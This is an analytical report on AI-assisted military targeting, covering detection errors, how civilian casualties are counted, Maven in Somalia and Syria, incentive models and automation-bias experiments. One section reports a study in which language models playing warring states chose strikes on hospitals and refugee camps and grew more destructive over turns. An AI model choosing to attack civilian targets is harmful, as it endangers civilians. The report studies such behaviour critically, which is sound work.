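Precision and recall also depend on the confidence threshold. A detection model normally gives each label a confidence score, and its operators choose how high the score must be before a flag appears on the screen. Lowering the threshold brings up more launchers but also more vegetable lorries. A developer can therefore raise either precision or recall, while lowering the other, without improving the model. The threshold is useful only if high scores go with correct labels. In Simpson's test they evidently didn't, so an analyst who accepted only high-confidence labels could still have accepted many wrong ones.

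The acceptable error rate depends on what surrounds the target. Manson told Hendrix that people in the programme distinguished war at sea, where a miss hits water, from war in a city, where it hits civilians. They expected the military to accept more risk at sea. A model good enough for use at sea could be far too dangerous in a city, even with the same score.

### Errors that an image test misses

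An image test usually compares a model's labels with the labels people gave the same pictures. A tool that scored 100 percent could still contribute to an attack on civilians.

One reason is that the test pictures may resemble the training pictures more than the battlefield does. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted by Defense One, calls a model brittle if it fails outside a narrow set of conditions. Maven's models performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson told Hendrix that in later work on tracking ships, spray on the lens could make an algorithm lose the vessel. More varied training data would help, but it is scarce. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and when the Maven team wanted data for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives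 on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Developers can generate artificial pictures, but these may leave out things the developers did not think of.

Such errors can sometimes be fixed once somebody notices them. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes how staff supporting Ukraine gathered new satellite imagery and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The recovery was impressive, but the need for it means that the first people to use a model in a new place are partly testing it.

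A second kind of error is in the records. A building that once housed soldiers may have become a school since anyone last updated its file. A model trained to recognise buildings would not catch this error, because it could label the building correctly while the file was wrong about who used it.

Inferences about people are even harder to test. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the process into stages at which a civilian can wrongly become a target. Commanders first decide which class of people they may lawfully attack, such as members of a particular armed group. Staff then choose a method and features for sorting people into that class, and a person or a program does the sorting. Finally, someone locates the right individual. If commanders have wrongly decided that everyone on the group's payroll is a lawful target, even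 a classifier that makes no sorting errors will identify the group's civilian clerks as targets. If the features are poor, a relative who borrows a fighter's phone may be mistaken for a fighter.

Wolf uses Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100, as an example, while noting that the facts are in dispute. Any error rate for such a system depends on who decides the right answer. Someone can eventually look inside a lorry to check what it carried, but whether a man belonged to an armed group may remain disputed even after his death. If the testers rely on the same intelligence files as the tool, they will reproduce its mistakes.

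A correct label can also come with an imprecise location, and a test that scores only the label would miss the error. According to Kraus, the target data that US forces passed to Ukraine with Maven's help often gave slightly imprecise locations. A small error might only waste a shell in open country, but in a town it can mean hitting the house next door.

The tool may also identify and locate a target correctly but miss the civilians beside it. In one case from Manson's book, though, software detected a civilian faster than a person did. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had been in view for 40 seconds. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a good reason to use such a tool to detect people, but one replayed video isn't enough to estimate how often it would miss them. A model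 trained to detect only launchers wouldn't flag the shepherd, and nobody can count the people indoors from overhead video.

### Language models that choose targets

Language models can recommend actions as well as describe a situation, so evaluations also have to examine their recommendations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models playing countries at war would choose to attack civilians. In each simulation, one model plays all six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, every country can take three actions from a menu of 30, and the next turn opens with a summary of everyone's choices. Half of the actions are strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

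Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, divided equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, not a percentage. The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets.

Two further measures estimate severity. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian strike a casualty value by averaging the civilian casualties in three real attacks from the previous ten years. A strike on a bridge scores 5, a hospital 210 and a residential city 221. The first measure is the average value of all the dual-use and civilian strikes a model chose, and the second is the average value of the worst such strike in each simulation.

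| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one | About two thirds | About one third | About one sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes differed statistically significantly only between Llama and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes, and the region had little effect on how often they attacked civilian targets. All three became more destructive as the simulations went on. The average casualty value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

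Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and about 42 of these would be civilian strikes if the countries chose at random from the menu. Even Llama chose far fewer, but there should be no attacks on hospitals at all. The models did not misidentify these targets, because the menu labelled each one.

The casualty measures assign no value to strikes on military targets, so a model could bomb a weapons factory in the middle of a city without affecting its score. The average can also improve as the harm gets worse. A model that attacks one hospital and one bridge averages about 108 casualties per strike. If it attacks 19 more bridges, its average falls to about 15, while the total rises from 215 to 310.

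Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the casualty values are only rough indicators for comparing models. The models were also playing governments, which is a different task from advising a targeting cell, and they were ordinary commercial versions without military training. Newer models have replaced all three, and the test did not include Claude, the model that Manson says US forces used alongside Maven in Iran. The test also had no human baseline, so the results can't show whether officers given the same menu would have attacked fewer hospitals.

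## How is civilian harm counted, and has it changed where AI was introduced?

On 1 April 2018, an American airstrike hit a vehicle near El Buur, a town in central Somalia. US Africa Command, which runs American operations there, announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) added a teenage boy, raising the official count of civilian deaths to three.

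### How the Pentagon counts

Congress has required this annual report since 2018. Few other countries' armed forces publish anything like it.

A case normally starts with an allegation, which may come from the unit that fired, a journalist, a charity or a relative. Staff in a civilian harm assessment cell first look for an American operation near the reported place and time. If they can't find one, they may recommend dropping the case. Otherwise, people who had no direct part in the strike review the footage, planning records, intelligence and anything outsiders have sent in. They accept the allegation if they judge it more likely than not that US forces killed or injured a civilian.

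That is a fairly low threshold, but many allegations have never reached a full assessment. Responsible Statecraft (2022) described 70 cases in which the monitoring group Airwars examined how the US-led Coalition had handled claims from Iraq and Syria. The first stage was a yes/no checklist, and a single "no" made an allegation "non-credible". The Coalition took further steps in only seven of the 70 cases. In at least 18, it rejected the allegation before Airwars had responded. Under a Pentagon instruction of December 2023, staff should now go back to the source for missing details where practicable.

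The total also depends on who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon leaves out people who lost their legal protection by taking part in hostilities, so an error about someone's status before a strike can carry over into the casualty count. In 2025, US forces began attacking people in the Western Hemisphere whom the government calls "narco-terrorists". The annual report records no civilian casualties from these attacks and refers readers to the legal definitions of "civilian" and "combatant".

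### Why outsiders reach different totals

Airwars works mainly from local evidence. Its researchers read local-language news and social media every day, archive claims of civilian deaths, and try to match them with known strikes. Airwars' *Methodology* sets out how they grade each claim:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A force has accepted responsibility |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources, and a likely or confirmed strike nearby |
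| Weak | One source |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible |
| Discounted | Evidence that the dead were fighters, that someone else was responsible, or that no civilian was harmed |

Airwars usually gives a range for the number of deaths because sources disagree. It can't see drone footage or targeting files, and it acknowledges that it often can't verify a claim any further. The Pentagon has the footage but often lacks witness accounts. For the three strikes in Yemen in its latest report, the units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the area was contested. For a 2018 ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, investigators had interviews and site visits, and the Pentagon has now accepted that the operation killed eight civilians and injured 14.

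The Pentagon and Airwars disagree about the civilian death toll of the 2025 Yemen campaign mostly because they accept different incidents. The Pentagon accepted 153 deaths, all in those three strikes, and was still assessing 15 more incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) put the toll at no fewer than 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. DeCamp's *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (2026) reports a third count, by the Yemen Data Project, of at least 238. The Pentagon and Airwars nearly agree about individual strikes. For the port of Ras Isa, the Pentagon accepted 80 deaths and Airwars had counted at least 84. For a strike on a house in Sanaa, the Pentagon accepted five deaths and Airwars had initially counted three to four.

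Clerical mistakes can also change the count. For the third strike, at Saada, a table in the annual report lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the accompanying text gives 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 killed uses the table's figure, and if the text is right, it should be 132.

The gap is far wider in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from 37 incidents that it grades as fair or confirmed. Local sources alleged 244 to 407 deaths when weaker claims are included. The US military had accepted five. Part of the difference may be civilians whom the military counted as militants. Africa Command initially counted the woman and child at El Buur as "terrorists", and Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) raised the possibility that other official militant totals also include civilians.

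Airwars could also be counting deaths that Americans did not cause. Other forces bomb Somalia, and witnesses can't always tell whose aircraft it was. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes there between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Deaths that nobody reports will be missing from both totals.

### Why harm can rarely be traced to a tool

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later acknowledged that the strikes had killed one civilian, and al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence.

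This looked like the first official admission that an AI-assisted strike had killed a civilian, so Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command about it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true if nobody recorded which targets the software had helped to find, but in that case the first gives little assurance that AI was not used.

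Secrecy is part of the problem, but the military itself may not know whether AI has affected civilian harm. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The Pentagon's instruction lists identifying the causes of harm as one purpose of these assessments. An assessor who doesn't ask whether software suggested the target, or what it showed the analyst, can't tell whether the software was a cause.

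A box marked "AI used" would help, but it would not be enough to explain a death. If the car was a lawful target and Maven identified it correctly, al-Rawi's death involved no identification error. The cause might instead be the choice of weapon, the timing, or a failure to notice him. To establish the tool's part, an investigator would need to know what the software flagged, what the staff did with that information, and whether they would have found the car without it.

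### Somalia before and after Maven

Because records of individual strikes are so poor, the investigative journalist Namir Shabibi tried comparing whole periods. His *Maven's dawn* (2026), published by Airwars, gives December 2017 as the date the Pentagon introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, citing Manson's book. The Intercept published a version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), on the same day as the Airwars article. The ratios below are based on the article's figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

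| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Deaths rose 3.2-fold because there were 2.4 times as many strikes and each killed, on average, 1.3 times as many people. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

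The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). Those harmful strikes caused between two and three deaths each, on average, in both periods, so they did not become individually worse. The rise in their share could be due to chance. With numbers this small, a difference at least as large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The rise in the total number of strikes is much harder to attribute to chance.

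Maven is one possible reason for the additional strikes, since it was meant to help find more targets faster, but the rules had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. For most of the Obama years, they also had to judge that a suspected member of al-Shabaab, the main Islamist insurgent group, was a threat to the United States before targeting that person. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive let Africa Command kill anyone it deemed a member, with less coordination between the military and intelligence agencies before strikes. That change alone could have produced more strikes and more mistakes about who was a fighter. Amnesty International documented 14 deaths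 in five strikes from this period, and The Intercept (2019) linked the toll to the looser rules. Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings.

The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Cipher Brief reported that an official review of the war in Iraq and Syria found that delegating approval was not a major factor in rising civilian casualties there. This slightly weakens delegation as a rival explanation, although the military was reviewing its own decisions in a different war.

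The "before" period also includes about nine months of the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old policy from the new one. The "after" period may not reflect regular use of Maven, because analysts in Somalia soon gave up on the first algorithms, and which strikes later versions supported is still classified.

The baseline is also small enough for a few events to change the result. Ten civilians died in a joint US-Somali raid at Bariire in August 2017. If Airwars included that raid, it accounts for 40 percent of the earlier deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* database lists a strike on 6 December 2017 that killed between zero and five civilians, but Africa Command denies carrying out any strike in the area that day. If Airwars counted five deaths, moving them to the other period would change the 3.2-fold rise to 2.5-fold or 4.2-fold, depending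 on which period they were first counted in. Growing interest from journalists and human rights groups may also mean that more of the later deaths were reported.

A rate as high as one in five can also occur without Maven. An investigation quoted by Common Dreams (2017) found that one in five of the Coalition strikes it identified had killed a civilian, and it appeared in November 2017, the month before Maven reached that war. The investigation counted only strikes that killed someone, while the Somali figures include injuries, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

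The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia. They are good evidence against the claim that Maven's early years were a success for civilian protection, but much weaker evidence that Maven made things worse. The Intercept article also says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role from a large sample is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Maven could even have prevented some deaths, if the looser rules would otherwise have pushed the toll higher.

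A more informative comparison would be between the months from March to December 2017, when US forces had the looser rules but not Maven, and the two years that followed. The main rule change would then apply to both periods, though the first might have too few strikes to support a firm conclusion. A count of the strikes that used Maven would be better, but only the Pentagon could supply it.

The comparison is no easier for more recent years. On 30 January 2025, President Trump reinstated the strike rules from his first term (White House, *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, 2026). Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments that year. It has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026 (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). The Guardian (2026) found that a US strike on the town of Jamaame in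 November 2025 had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. The US has not admitted any of these deaths. The annual report lists no civilian killed by a 2025 strike in Somalia, though Africa Command still had three allegations open.

### The vehicle at Barisha

The best-documented link between Maven and alleged civilian deaths comes from Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a labourer named Barakat home from work. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi relates it, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

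Barakat told NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit him and his two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but has never released the results.

The software's contribution is clearer here than in Somalia. If the people watching had missed the vehicle, then without Maven the commander would probably not have ordered the attack at that moment. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of its detections would score this one as a success, and even as a case where it outperformed people. If the men were civilians, the fatal mistake came afterwards, when somebody decided that the vehicle was a threat. Better recall can therefore endanger civilians if people rush the identification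 that follows, as they may well do during a raid.

The military hasn't publicly confirmed that the vehicle Maven detected was the one carrying Barakat, or explained why the commander considered it hostile. Because the military rejected the claim, its official civilian toll for the incident is zero, and any evaluation that relied on official figures would record no harm.

### Could AI reduce the harm?

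AI's ability to notice what people miss could also save lives. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, used an analysis of several thousand incidents to identify how military operations come to harm civilians. Their paper, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), suggests four promising uses of AI.

The first is software that could monitor the area around the target and alert the crew if people wander in, since crews tend to fixate on the target itself. A second program could compare the images that staff used to estimate civilian harm with newer ones taken just before the strike. If three more cars are now parked outside the building, the estimate may be out of date. A third could warn a crew that they were no longer following the vehicle they had been tracking, but a different one. The fourth would look for protected symbols,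 such as a red cross on a roof. Australia's armed forces have already run field experiments with this fourth idea, which Lewis and Ilachinski say demonstrated its usefulness.

More false alarms are acceptable from tools like these than from a launcher detector. A crew that pauses because the software has mistaken a goat for a child loses a minute and perhaps the target. An alert that was wrong nine times out of ten might still be worth having, provided crews didn't learn to ignore it.

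The first two proposals would mainly protect people near a target and do less for people whom the military has mistaken for the target. At Barisha, the commander would have learned little from an alert that there were people in the vehicle, since the question was who they were. Tracking software would help if a crew had confused two vehicles, and symbol recognition would help if the vehicle were an ambulance. Lewis and Ilachinski similarly argue that precision-guided weapons do not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target.

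Palantir has demonstrated software that helps check for civilians near proposed targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the company's Collateral Concern Check, which searches a chosen radius around a target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may be. It always uses the no-strike list, and commanders can add other sources and require several checks. A second application, Target Workbench, has optional AI that looks for signs of civilians in less structured sources, including aid workers' reports, photographs and social media posts. An officer confirms or rejects each finding and can include confirmed findings in later checks.

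This could address a weakness in existing practice, since the no-strike list can be out of date and nobody has time to read every aid agency's reports during a fast operation. But the user chooses the search radius and most of the data. A search within 50 metres will return fewer concerns than one within 500, and any search will miss a family that moved into an empty house last week unless someone recorded the move. A result of "no concerns found" therefore means only that the chosen sources contained none within the chosen radius.

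The effect of such a tool on total harm also depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who supports these tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approval for a strike in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Software that provided that certainty sooner might make each strike safer but also allow many more strikes, so total civilian deaths could still rise. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian harm, but sees a tension between its speed and the need to assess the civilian surroundings thoroughly.

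Deptula doesn't expect these checks to be useful in a war with China, where there could be thousands of targets a day and the most valuable ones would be far from civilians. But an anonymous Pentagon official in the same article expected speed and Chinese jamming to increase the danger to civilians, and thought even a small reduction in that danger was worth pursuing.

Palantir now promotes its software partly as a way to protect civilians, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported. Responding to the Somalia findings, a company spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. The company gave no casualty figures, and its demonstrations showed what the software can find rather than how many deaths it has prevented. Lewis and Ilachinski describe potential uses, and the Australian experiments tested symbol recognition. None of these sources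 reports a measured reduction in civilian casualties.

The lack of such a figure doesn't prove that the tools fail, because a cancelled strike leaves no casualties to count. But a military could record how often an alert led a crew to delay or cancel an attack, and check afterwards whether civilians had been there. As of 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski had not seen any military seeking to field tools for their value in protecting civilians. The Pentagon has since cut funding for civilian-protection roles.

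## Why might measuring speed weaken checks on error?

A targeting cell can end up checking less if its leaders reward speed, which they can measure, but have no good measure of accuracy. This can happen even if everyone in the cell wants both. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists' standard model of the problem, in which workers' jobs have several parts and an employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover.

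### Two tasks and one measure

The model has a principal, here a commander, and an agent, here an analyst. The analyst puts effort *t*₁ into nominating targets and *t*₂ into verifying them. This effort costs the analyst *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) in tiredness and strain, and brings the commander a benefit *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The commander can't see effort directly, but has a signal of the nominating effort, *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ*². There is no signal of the verifying effort. The analyst's reward is therefore:

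*w* = *αx* + *β*

Here *β* is fixed pay and *α* is the extra reward for each unit of measured nominating. If the best plan involves some of both tasks, the best value of *α* is:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more nominating and a little more verifying, and *r* measures how strongly the analyst dislikes risk. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the analyst does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much harder each task makes the other. The most important part is the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, the amount of verifying the analyst gives up for each extra unit of nominating.

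Suppose an extra unit of nominating is worth 10 to the commander and an extra unit of verifying is worth 15. Suppose also that the software measures nominating perfectly, so the variance is zero and the denominator is 1. If the two tasks didn't compete, the best reward would be 10. If each unit of nominating displaces half a unit of verifying, the best reward falls to 10 − 7.5, or 2.5. If it displaces 0.8 of a unit, the best reward is −2, so the commander should penalise nominations. A commander who thinks only about nominating would still offer 10 and get too many nominations and too little verification.

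The effect is strongest when the analyst divides one supply of attention among tasks and finds a minute of each equally demanding. On fixed pay, the analyst is content to work a normal shift and will divide it however the commander asks. Even a small reward for nominations leads the analyst to spend the whole shift nominating. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract has no bonus. Their example is a builder whose finishing date is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not.

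The model therefore predicts that a sensible organisation will limit rewards for speed, not that every organisation will let speed crowd out verification. There is some evidence that businesses do this. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the rest. Managers of restaurants owned by the same chains typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a bonus would draw those managers away from looking after the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure.

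They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A military could set a quota for the people who nominate targets but none for a separate team that verifies the targets. Vetting by intelligence agencies already resembles this, but it is optional. Many more nominations would also still leave the verification team less time for each.

### How well does the model fit a targeting cell?

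The result depends on nominating and verifying targets competing for the same effort. That is likely when the same few people do both under time pressure, but software could change it. If the tool that finds a lorry also brings up last week's footage and the no-strike list, nominating the lorry makes it easier to verify. *C*₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding nominations would encourage more verification.

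The argument that measuring speed weakens checks on error also depends on verification being hard to measure. In an exercise, where the correct answers are known, a commander could score and reward both speed and verification, but the same scheme might have bad effects at the front.

Another difficulty is that armies don't pay analysts by the target. An analyst might instead hope for praise or promotion, and a software company for the next contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions over periods of up to a year, and acknowledged that they had applied it beyond those cases. In the model, measuring speed has no effect unless someone's prospects depend on the result.

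Few analysts are indifferent to killing a family by mistake, so most should do some checking even when it isn't rewarded. The model allows for this, since it includes people who do unrewarded work because they value it. But the benefit *B* is the commander's, and civilians have no say in it. If a commander puts little value on civilians' safety, the analyst may check very little even without a quota. Better measurement wouldn't fix that, because the commander is already getting what they want.

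Writers on military AI make this argument less formally. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that people have less opportunity to deliberate when success becomes associated with the speed and scale of targeting. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) blames institutions more than software, because doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgement as an obligation or as "friction to be minimized". Both arguments are plausible, but neither source provides measurements to support them.

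### Goodhart's law and the body count

Rewarding people for doing well on a measure can also make it less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Holmstrom and Milgrom mention an example from 1989, when a geography teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

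The best-known military example is the body count in Vietnam. The war had no clear front line to measure progress by, so American commanders counted enemy dead, and an officer's reputation could depend on the total. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who became a historian, surveyed Army generals who had served there, and most of those who replied said units often inflated the count.

During Operation Speedy Express in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters but captured only about 750 weapons. An internal Army inquiry, later found by the historian Nick Turse, estimated that the operation may have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. A unit could raise its body count by recording a dead farmer as a guerrilla, so the measure could both hide civilian deaths and reward units for causing them.

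A count of target nominations is less dangerous than a body count because it can rise without anyone being killed. It is also harder to fake because the software keeps the log. But a targeting cell can raise the count without lying by lowering the confidence threshold and nominating objects that are more doubtful.

The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is a matter of judgement. Some militaries also set a limit on expected civilian deaths. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) fears that AI tools, working at speed and on a large scale, will reduce the judgement to a calculation. A military with a limit of ten deaths could then approve any strike expected to kill nine civilians, even if the target has little military value. Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes help to prevent violations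 of the law.

### How many seconds does each target get?

A person who handles 30 targets an hour has 120 seconds for each. At 80 an hour, the rate one officer estimated for Maven, this falls to 45 seconds. If 20 people shared the Army's hoped-for 1,000 decisions an hour equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If only five of them made the decisions, each would have 18 seconds. If all 20 took part but two people had to examine every target separately, each would have 36 seconds per examination.

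These averages can mislead. Twenty people working for an hour have 72,000 seconds between them. If 950 of the 1,000 decisions are easy dismissals that take ten seconds each, the cell still has 62,500 seconds for the other 50, or almost 21 minutes each. The person who signs off may also be the last of several people to look at a target. Forty-five seconds limits what that person can check, but the others may have spent much longer.

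Whether 45 seconds is enough depends on the question. Research cited in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people matched faces with about 60 percent accuracy when they saw them for 0.2 seconds. With two seconds they reached nearly 90 percent, about the same as with no limit. Forty-five seconds might similarly be plenty of time to decide whether a picture shows a tank. It would be far too short to find out whether soldiers still use a particular building, because the answer isn't in the picture.

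### What happens to the time that software saves?

Supporters of these tools can use the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. In an invented example, an analyst without the tool spends 90 of the 120 seconds assembling data and 30 checking it, and the tool cuts assembly to 15 seconds.

| | Targets an hour | Seconds for each | Assembling | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 30 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
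| With the tool, same volume | 30 | 120 | 15 | 105 |
| With the tool, higher volume | 80 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| With the tool, higher still | 120 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

If the volume stays at 30 targets an hour, the time for checking each one more than triples. At 80 an hour, the analyst has exactly as long to check each target as before the tool was introduced, and above 80 the analyst has less. In general, if an analyst handles *n* targets an hour and assembling the data for each takes *a* seconds, the time left for checking each target is 3,600/*n* − *a* seconds. The tool reduces *a*, so whether checking time rises or falls depends on the *n* that commanders choose.

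Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" users would hand technical details to the system and spend more time on choices such as how to comply with the law.

Total errors can rise even if checking time per target stays the same. Suppose 5 percent of sign-offs are wrong. An analyst who works through a list of 240 targets makes 12 wrong sign-offs, whether the list takes eight hours or three. If the analyst keeps up the faster rate for all eight hours, they sign off on 640 targets, 32 of them wrongly. The effect on civilians therefore also depends on whether the time saved is used to approve more targets.

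Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that destruction could grow enormously without a single wrong identification or broken rule. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, sometimes because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Shereshevsky says that this argument is theoretical and that an army without such tools might still attack as many targets as it could.

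When a launcher is about to fire, an analyst has little time, whatever headquarters chooses to measure, and a faster tool can free up seconds for checking. But a daily quota creates time pressure that the enemy didn't impose. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) want a treaty, or failing that national doctrine and manuals, to help armed forces resist a drift toward "warfare at AI speed".

### How readily do people accept wrong advice?

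Extra time helps only if people use it to check for errors. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice have produced very different results.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. In its first experiment, 135 people from a university played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants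 could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In a second experiment, 423 online participants did so 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, worse than tossing a coin. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know its advice was random.

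Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so people can trust a machine too much without being hurried. But extra time was of little use, because the symbol had gone and they had nothing to check. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 percent, and deferring to an adviser makes some sense when you are that unsure. An analyst who can replay the footage is in a better position. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". It is mildly reassuring that participants were also less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians.

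Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task that people could check, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more likely to trust its advice.

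Three years later, cadets at the US military academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by checking the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public an estimated 18.2 percent.

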